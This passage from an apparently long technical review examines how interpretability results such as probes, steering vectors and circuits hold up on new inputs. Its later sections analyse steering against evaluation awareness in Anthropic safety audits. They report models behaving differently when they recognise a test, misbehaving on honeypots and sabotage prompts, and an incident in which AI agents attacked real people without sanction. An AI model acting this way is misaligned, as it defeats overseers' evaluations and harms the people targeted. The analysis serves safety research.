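On average, counterfactual simulation improved AUROC under input shifts by 13.84% over earlier baselines, and it was the best method for eight of the ten shifts. The size of the improvement varied greatly. The table gives seven of the shifts, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

| Input shift | Confidence score | Correctness probe, last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
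|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, example cities from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
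| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The largest gains over confidence scores were on the indirect object and PriceTag tasks, for which researchers had a complete algorithm. The gains were small on MMLU and on the reworded UnlearnHP question, and a confidence score did clearly better on longer UnlearnHP passages. Value probing beat the best confidence score on only five of the ten shifts.

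On familiar inputs, causal features had little or no advantage on three of the five tasks. An ordinary correctness probe scored 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.940 on UnlearnHP, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. On MMLU, the best confidence score was 0.810, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. The advantage appeared when the inputs changed. When PriceTag used a new currency symbol, the probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856.

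In a further test on RAVEL, a larger shift hurt confidence scores much more than counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues included two example cities from the same country in each prompt. With Vietnamese examples, the model was still 89% accurate, and the best confidence score (0.933) did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With Surinamese examples, accuracy was 72% and the confidence score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

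Reading activations from the right place did not make a probe reliable on new inputs. A correctness probe that Huang and colleagues trained on the causal variable itself also scored 0.955 on familiar PriceTag prompts but fell to 0.693 with a new currency. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn any feature of the subspace that happens to separate them. Counterfactual simulation instead checks whether the subspace's contents still have the expected effect on the output.

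### What a correct prediction leaves open

Counterfactual simulation is itself an activation intervention. It combines part of an activation from a shifted prompt with the rest of one from a familiar prompt, and that combination may never occur in a natural run. A patched run could therefore fail because the model didn't compute the variable on the new input, or because the combination disrupted later layers. This ambiguity matters little if the only aim is to predict errors, since a low score is useful whenever it correlates with wrong answers, but it matters more if a researcher wants to know why the model failed.

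The method can also confirm a wrong answer. If the position variable has the wrong value and the model uses it, the patched runs will match the model's wrong answer. On the indirect object task, Huang and colleagues avoid this by allowing the expected position to come from the test sentence instead of the model's answer. But anyone who can work out that position already knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's directly. The near-perfect scores on this task are therefore better evidence about the position variable than about how well the method would work when the right answer is unknown.

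Value probing has a different weakness. A linear classifier becomes more confident as an activation moves further from the boundary between two values, so high confidence is not evidence that the activation is natural. If an ordinary activation has a linear score of 2, the classifier gives it a probability of 0.88. An activation with a score of 20 gets a probability of almost exactly 1, even if it is far outside the natural range.

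Neither method tests whether an explanation is complete. MMLU includes questions on abstract algebra and international law, but the explanation covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.810 with the misleading option. A partial explanation can help predict errors, but accurate predictions don't show that researchers have found the rest of the mechanism. The shifts also kept the task the same, so the results provide little evidence about inputs that call for a different algorithm.

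### Probes on new data

A probe reads activations without changing them, so if it fails on new inputs, an intervention can't be the cause. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B, one using a sparse autoencoder's features and the other using logistic regression on the model's own activations. The researchers hoped that interpretable features would be less sensitive to changes in the input. They trained both kinds on eight tasks, then tested them on 300 shifted examples per task, which included translated sentences, altered names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On average, the sparse autoencoder probes did worse than logistic regression.

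One task was to detect the phrase "living room". According to an automatic description, the best feature responded to mentions of living rooms. The feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The description was accurate for the inputs it was based on but too broad to hold across languages.

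The probes failed mainly because even relevant features did not carry over. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on a test of logical relationships between texts, much less than the shift had lowered it.

A feature can also classify well for the wrong reason. In a dataset of human and AI text, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Logistic regression also relied on punctuation, so the problem isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

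Other probes have transferred well. A talk at ICML's Actionable Interpretability workshop described probes that detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those whose text suggests that significant harm could result. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic data and obtained a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. Medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task performed comparably.

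A monitor with a high AUROC on real text can still raise mostly false alarms on live traffic, where the cases of interest may be rare. For example, suppose a probe flags 90% of high-stakes conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995. If half the conversations were high-stakes, the AUROC would be the same, but nearly all the flags would be correct.

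Predicting how a model will behave on new inputs doesn't always require a causal test. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fit more than one rule, so different networks could learn different rules and disagree on new strings. The researchers found that they could predict how the networks would generalise by observing attention patterns, without intervening. Huang and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that causal features are good predictors, but not that they are the only ones.

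### Steering vectors on other inputs

A steering vector faces both shifts at once when researchers add it to activations on prompts that differ from those used to build it. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They steered each model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured its score for the intended answer minus its score for the other answer. They defined a vector's steerability as the slope of the best-fitting line through these differences, plotted against steering strength. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

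Steerability varied widely even on prompts like those used to build the vectors. On several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. Averages can hide this. If the slope is 2 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, the average is 0.5, and the vector appears to work.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option A and others when it was option B, although each was the intended answer equally often in the training data. Such a vector may partly represent the answer format instead of the trait.

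Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering still tended to work best on the datasets where it had worked best before, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. But it was weaker on average than before the change, and for some traits it transferred poorly. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak.

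When a vector works poorly on new inputs, either the vector has failed to transfer or those inputs are hard to steer with any vector. Tan and colleagues separated these possibilities with a ratio:

relative steerability = (slope on B of the vector built on A) / (slope on B of the vector built on B)

For example, suppose a vector built on dataset A has a slope of 2 on A and 0.4 on dataset B, while a vector built on B has a slope of 0.5 on B. The first vector's slope falls by 80% between datasets, but its relative steerability is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so most of the drop occurs because B is harder to steer.

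The distinction mattered in a July 2026 study by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, so the researchers built steering vectors to make models mention the hint.

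Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models tested. With the professor hint, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 6 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Yet a vector built on one kind of hint or question worked about as well on other kinds as vectors built for them. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had almost no effect on MMLU or the reasoning tasks, but vectors built on either set still increased mentions of the hint on the science questions, as did vectors built on the science questions themselves.

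Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether steering merely made the hint more noticeable. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted answer about as often with steering (35%) as without (32%). Among those cases, the share in which it failed to mention the hint fell from 31% without steering to 5% with it. This counts against steering having worked by making the model follow the hint more, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning accurately described how the model reached its answer.

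Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that a vector would be reliable in Llama-2-7b-Chat, using 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups overlapped less along the steering direction. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

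Examples used to build a steering vector can transfer less well to a new model than to new prompts. *Genesis Steering* (2026) selected examples that statistical tests suggested were in the training data of Tülu-3-8B. Vectors built from them controlled excessive refusal in that model almost perfectly, with steerability between 0.983 and 1.000. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was not trained on those examples, and in that model they produced worse vectors than randomly chosen examples did.

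A steering vector can also change behavior it was not meant to affect. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a vector derived from training on insecure code made a model give harmful answers to unrelated requests. Claims that steering transfers to new inputs should therefore cover side effects on those inputs as well as the intended effect.

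### Circuits on changed prompts

Testing whether a circuit holds on new prompts is harder, because its score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined this dependence for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small without changing the task. The circuit reproduced less of the model's behaviour with resample ablation than with mean ablation. Its score rose when the mean came from a larger set of prompts, and changed when the researchers ablated individual connections instead of whole components. Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

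When researchers test a circuit on new prompts by replacing the components outside it with their average outputs, they have to choose whether to compute those averages on the original prompts or the new ones. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs about 4 on the original prompts and about 10 on the new ones, with little variation within either group. Using the old average on the new prompts changes the component's output by about 6, so the circuit may appear to fail because the ablation has moved the network off its natural distribution for those prompts. Using an average computed on the new prompts hardly changes the output. A fair test should report both results, because the first combines an input shift with a large activation shift, while the second mostly avoids the activation shift.

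Whether a circuit explanation holds on new inputs also depends on how detailed it is. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared two sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 small answers "Mary" to both. The study broke the circuit down into sparse-autoencoder features. The result largely agreed with the known circuit of attention heads, but the mechanism differed slightly between the two sentences. A claim about which heads take part could hold for both sentences even if a more detailed claim about their features holds for only one.

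A stronger test uses prompts on which the proposed algorithm should fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced prompts for GPT-2 small that can mention the recipient's name more than once. The original explanation is that the circuit finds the repeated name and avoids it, but this rule doesn't determine an answer when both names are repeated. If the model still answers correctly, it must be using something the rule leaves out, even if the same heads are active. The paper also describes earlier tests of circuits on new prompts as limited and mostly qualitative.

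Huang and colleagues found related evidence in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they identified the position variable using common American names. On sentences with names in Chinese, the variable's effect separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. This suggests that the model still used the variable when it answered correctly and often failed to use it properly when it answered incorrectly. The result doesn't show that every head in the GPT-2 circuit has an equivalent in Llama or keeps the same role.

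A circuit that changes on new inputs can also be informative, because the change is a sign that the model's behaviour may change too. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) formally defines when a model uses the same circuit across inputs, and shows in three case studies that this stability can predict some aspects of how well the model generalises. *Inside-Out* applies a similar idea to vision transformers, using properties of their circuits to choose between models and to monitor them after deployment when the new images have no labels.

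### Whether surviving one shift predicts surviving the other

Huang and colleagues compared the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of many candidate subspaces with how well each subspace predicted the model's errors. On familiar inputs, subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. IIA doesn't measure how far the patched activations were from natural ones, so this comparison doesn't directly test whether subspaces that survive an activation shift predict errors better.

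The more direct evidence comes from Grant and colleagues' ten-class network, in which lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy on classes left out of training. But that network was small and artificial, and the lower divergence may not have caused the higher accuracy.

Successful steering can also be a poor guide to how a model responds to new prompts. Mishra and colleagues could still steer a specially trained Llama past refusal, but the "Here" attack no longer worked on it. Probe accuracy can likewise fail to predict the effect of steering. Across four kinds of hint, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between how well a probe could detect that a model would mention the hint and how much steering changed whether it did.

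A direct test would score many explanations of the same model in two ways. The first score would measure how well each explanation predicts the results of interventions on familiar prompts as the activations move further from natural values. The second would measure how well it predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts without any intervention. Good explanations would probably do well on both, so the test should compare explanations that are equally accurate on familiar prompts without intervention. It should also include networks with planted pathways, some of which new prompts can activate and some of which only an intervention can. If the two scores are related only when new prompts can activate the pathways, an explanation's accuracy under altered activations matters for deployment mainly when those activations resemble the ones new inputs will produce.

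## Steering evidence in safety audits of frontier models

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, good results are a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. Anthropic has tried to check whether this is happening by steering its Claude models against directions that seem related to recognising a test, then measuring whether they behave worse. Such an experiment uses the model's behaviour under altered activations as evidence about its behaviour in deployment, where its activations are not altered.

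### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a published account of the model's safety tests, reports results on 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios designed to elicit unethical behaviour from a model. Sonnet 4.5 never behaved unethically in these scenarios, but over 80% of the time it wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness.

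Anthropic chose 14 directions to steer against:

- Four were sparse-autoencoder features that had become more active on tests for misbehaviour between an early version of the model and the final one. One responded to fake or suspicious content.
- Six were other features that the researchers found less systematically, for example by checking what was active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four were differences between activations on paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

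The researchers subtracted each direction at every token position. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the text incoherent, and excluded any garbled responses.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, unsteered | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves, unsteered | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves, steered | Sonnet 4 misbehaves, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
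| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most either did not raise misbehaviour or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably inflated it somewhat.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic suspected that parts of Sonnet 4.5's training had encouraged it to look out for tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed those parts and used no training prompts that resembled honeypots. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often, but by the end of training it mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

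Anthropic also changed how it steered. The table shows results from automated audits, in which one AI model puts another through long invented scenarios. Steering strength is relative to the length of an average activation in the middle layer.

| Model | Strength | Control directions | Effect on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.25, middle layer | Random sparse-autoencoder features | Modest rise, with similar but weaker effects from the controls |
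| Opus 4.6 | 0.1, all layers | Differences between neutral sentences | Moderate rise from one direction out of four |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 0.1, all layers | Differences between neutral sentences | Moderate rise from three new directions |

Steering affected Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-style tests but had little effect on the next two models. When steered, Opus 4.5 misbehaved slightly more on one of the three tests, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero on all three. In the audits, steering mainly made Opus 4.6 more willing to help with harmful requests. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above that of unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, even when steered, misbehaved less often than unsteered Opus 4.6.

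A small effect is reassuring only if steering stopped the model from recognising the test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. On a blackmail test, steering almost eliminated mentions of testing, but the oracle still found signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of responses. The oracle may have overstated this, because a single sign among 50 sampled tokens was enough to flag a response. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per token, 64% of responses would be flagged even if the model had no awareness of the test.

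Anthropic continued to describe the effects as limited, except possibly for Opus 4.7. The commentary *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its Opus 4.7 result moderately concerning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) again reports only modest effects on behaviour. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness, and that its AI graders may share the tested model's assumptions because most of them come from the same family.

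In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 added new measurements and described the models' awareness of being tested as significant and not always verbalised. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Awareness still seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour.

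### From the steered model to real use

The argument from these experiments to deployment has three steps:

1. In the tested scenarios, subtracting certain directions makes the model misbehave more often. This is an effect claim, and the experiment measures it directly.
2. Recognising a test normally restrains the model. This is a natural-mechanism claim, which requires the directions to carry that recognition and little else that affects behaviour.
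3. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model will misbehave more often than it does in tests. This is a transfer claim.

The third step assumes that a steered model in an artificial scenario behaves like an unsteered model in a real one. In a real situation, realistic details give the model no reason to think it is being tested. Steering suppresses the model's recognition of a test but leaves the artificial details in the prompt, so later layers may receive a combination that never occurs in real use. Almost no steered state exactly matches one that a prompt could produce, so the assumption depends on the mismatch not changing the model's decision.

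Errors in this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. For example, suppose steering raises misbehaviour from 0% to 8%, but 3 points of the increase come from general disruption. Suppose some recognition also survives and prevents misbehaviour in another 6% of scenarios. The rate without any recognition would then be 8 − 3 + 6 = 11%. If disruption accounted for 5 points and surviving recognition for 1, the rate would be 4%.

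Even an accurate rate would apply only to situations like the honeypots. If one conversation in 100,000 contained such a situation, a rate of 8% would mean misbehaviour in about one conversation in 1.25 million. A forecast of misbehaviour in deployment also needs an estimate of how often such situations arise.

Anthropic tested the second step without steering, using an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 that mentioned tests less often. It collected ten responses to each honeypot. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four awareness-related features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in natural behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

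Anthropic also argued that the feature for fake or suspicious content had probably helped reduce misbehaviour during training, since it became more active and steering against it made behaviour worse. Its later work on Mythos Preview weakens this kind of argument, because Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activity had changed during training, and the effect of a given feature often changed too.

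### Whether steering damages the model in general

Steering might also make a model misbehave by impairing its reasoning, so that it takes whatever action the scenario offers. In one steered transcript, Sonnet 4.5 took the unethical action without discussing it, although the unsteered model usually discusses such actions when it misbehaves on these tests. Anthropic acknowledged that impaired reasoning could explain the steered model's behavior.

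On the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, steering with ten random sparse-autoencoder features produced no misbehaviour, although their vectors had the same length as those of the ten chosen features. This is good evidence against the explanation that any strong intervention makes the model misbehave, but ten directions is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could raise misbehaviour, ten random picks would include none of them about 6% of the time.

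The controls were also a poor match for the four directions derived from paired sentences, because Anthropic had not standardised the lengths of those directions. Shafran and Geva compared random directions with differences of means and found that even directions of equal length can disrupt a model to different degrees. A better control would change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the tested direction does.

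In the Opus 4.5 audits, random features made behaviour worse, though less than the awareness directions did. Anthropic concluded that some, but probably not all, of the effect came from pushing the model out of distribution. In tests of deception and sycophancy, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the awareness directions did, and some awareness directions improved behaviour. The neutral sentence pairs used for Opus 4.6, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, are a closer control because Anthropic built them the same way as the awareness directions.

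Another result is evidence against steering causing general damage to the model. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice biology questions to see whether they had been hiding knowledge, the models' scores did not change significantly. Severe damage would probably have lowered the scores, but a short multiple-choice test could miss poorer judgement on a long task.

Comparing an awareness direction with random directions can't rule out that it also represents something else, such as ethical caution. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, partly because the paired sentences did not mention good or bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for one of the directions used on Mythos Preview, because it came from prompts about agents that behave differently when nobody is watching.

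The direction with the largest effect on Opus 4.6 contrasts an AI undergoing testing with one having a conversation with a user, so subtracting it also steers the model towards ordinary conversation. This might make the model more obliging, which would fit the increase in harmful cooperation. The other three awareness directions had much smaller effects, so it is unclear whether this one captured recognition of testing best or affected something else.

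### Evidence without altered activations

Anthropic also looked for awareness in Mythos Preview without changing its activations, using a tool that translates them into text. It found signs of awareness, most of them unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from real coding sessions inside the company. Most of those sessions were probably less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic warned that the rate could be higher in high-stakes use.

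Some audit scenarios produced especially high rates of unspoken awareness, but Mythos Preview's alignment scores on them were not obviously different from its scores on the others. This is only weak evidence that awareness has little effect on its behaviour, since the scenarios also differed in how much incentive they gave the model to misbehave.

A researcher can also change what the model is told. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models involved. If it acted because it thought the target was simulated, telling it the target was real should have made it attack less often.

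In October, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm in principle.

This result can't be a side effect of steering, but the model may not have believed what it was told. If it did, then thinking the target was simulated did not cause the attacks. Reading the model's activations during the replay, without changing them, might help distinguish these explanations.

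The replay also shows why a steering result from honeypots may not apply elsewhere. Recognising a test seems to make a model more careful in a honeypot, but in a hacking exercise it could make an attack seem harmless, so suppressing that recognition might improve behaviour. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they had improved or had become better at recognising the test.

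In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said this was because of greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Comparing steered and deployed behaviour

To check whether steering predicts deployment behaviour, researchers need to know how the unsteered model behaves in deployment. Hua and colleagues (2025), whose prompts Anthropic used to build some of its directions, therefore trained a model to write code in a particular style more often in tests than in deployment. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before that training. The steered model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was in a test.

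This is direct evidence that steering can recover deployment behaviour, at least for a simple habit researchers planted. Like Liu and Chen's planted pathways, it doesn't show how often the method works on behaviour that developed in ordinary training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies similar steering to six open-weight models and studies them in natural conversations and evaluations, which is closer to the comparison an audit needs.

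### Stress test or forecast

The case for steering as a stress test is that it can reveal a weakness before anyone uses the model. If behaviour gets worse when developers steer against the model's awareness of being tested, but not under well-matched controls, they have a reason to build more realistic tests and review the model's training. After Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic called for more realistic evaluations and changed how it trained Opus 4.5.

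A stress test can also compare versions of a model, even if it can't predict exactly how often each would misbehave in real use. Steering increased misbehaviour much more in the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final one, and on the honeypots the earlier version sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. This inference holds only if steering suppresses recognition about equally well in both versions, but steering does not have to reproduce the conditions of real use.

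The size of the effect is a much weaker basis for a forecast, because Anthropic chose steering strengths near the point where the text would start to degrade, and that point has no connection with deployment. A more relevant strength would bring the activation along the awareness direction to its usual level in real conversations. Researchers would also need to report results at several strengths, because misbehaviour that keeps rising after awareness has disappeared probably has another cause.

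Steering a feature in only one direction can also mislead researchers about what it does. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered a feature related to unsafe code during a task in which the model tended to take an unauthorised action. Steering against the feature reduced the misbehaviour because the model no longer considered the action. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced it, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

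Anthropic offered two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 results. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would do the same in deployment, and steering would remove a safeguard that real users would face. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, that this should not be very hard to test.

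Anthropic could test whether the steered model predicts deployment behavior by first measuring unspoken evaluation awareness in real conversations that contain harmful requests. If it is common there, suppressing it would make the steered model a poor guide to deployment. If it is rare, Anthropic could use steering to predict how often the model will comply with such requests, record the prediction before release, and compare it with the rate in real use.
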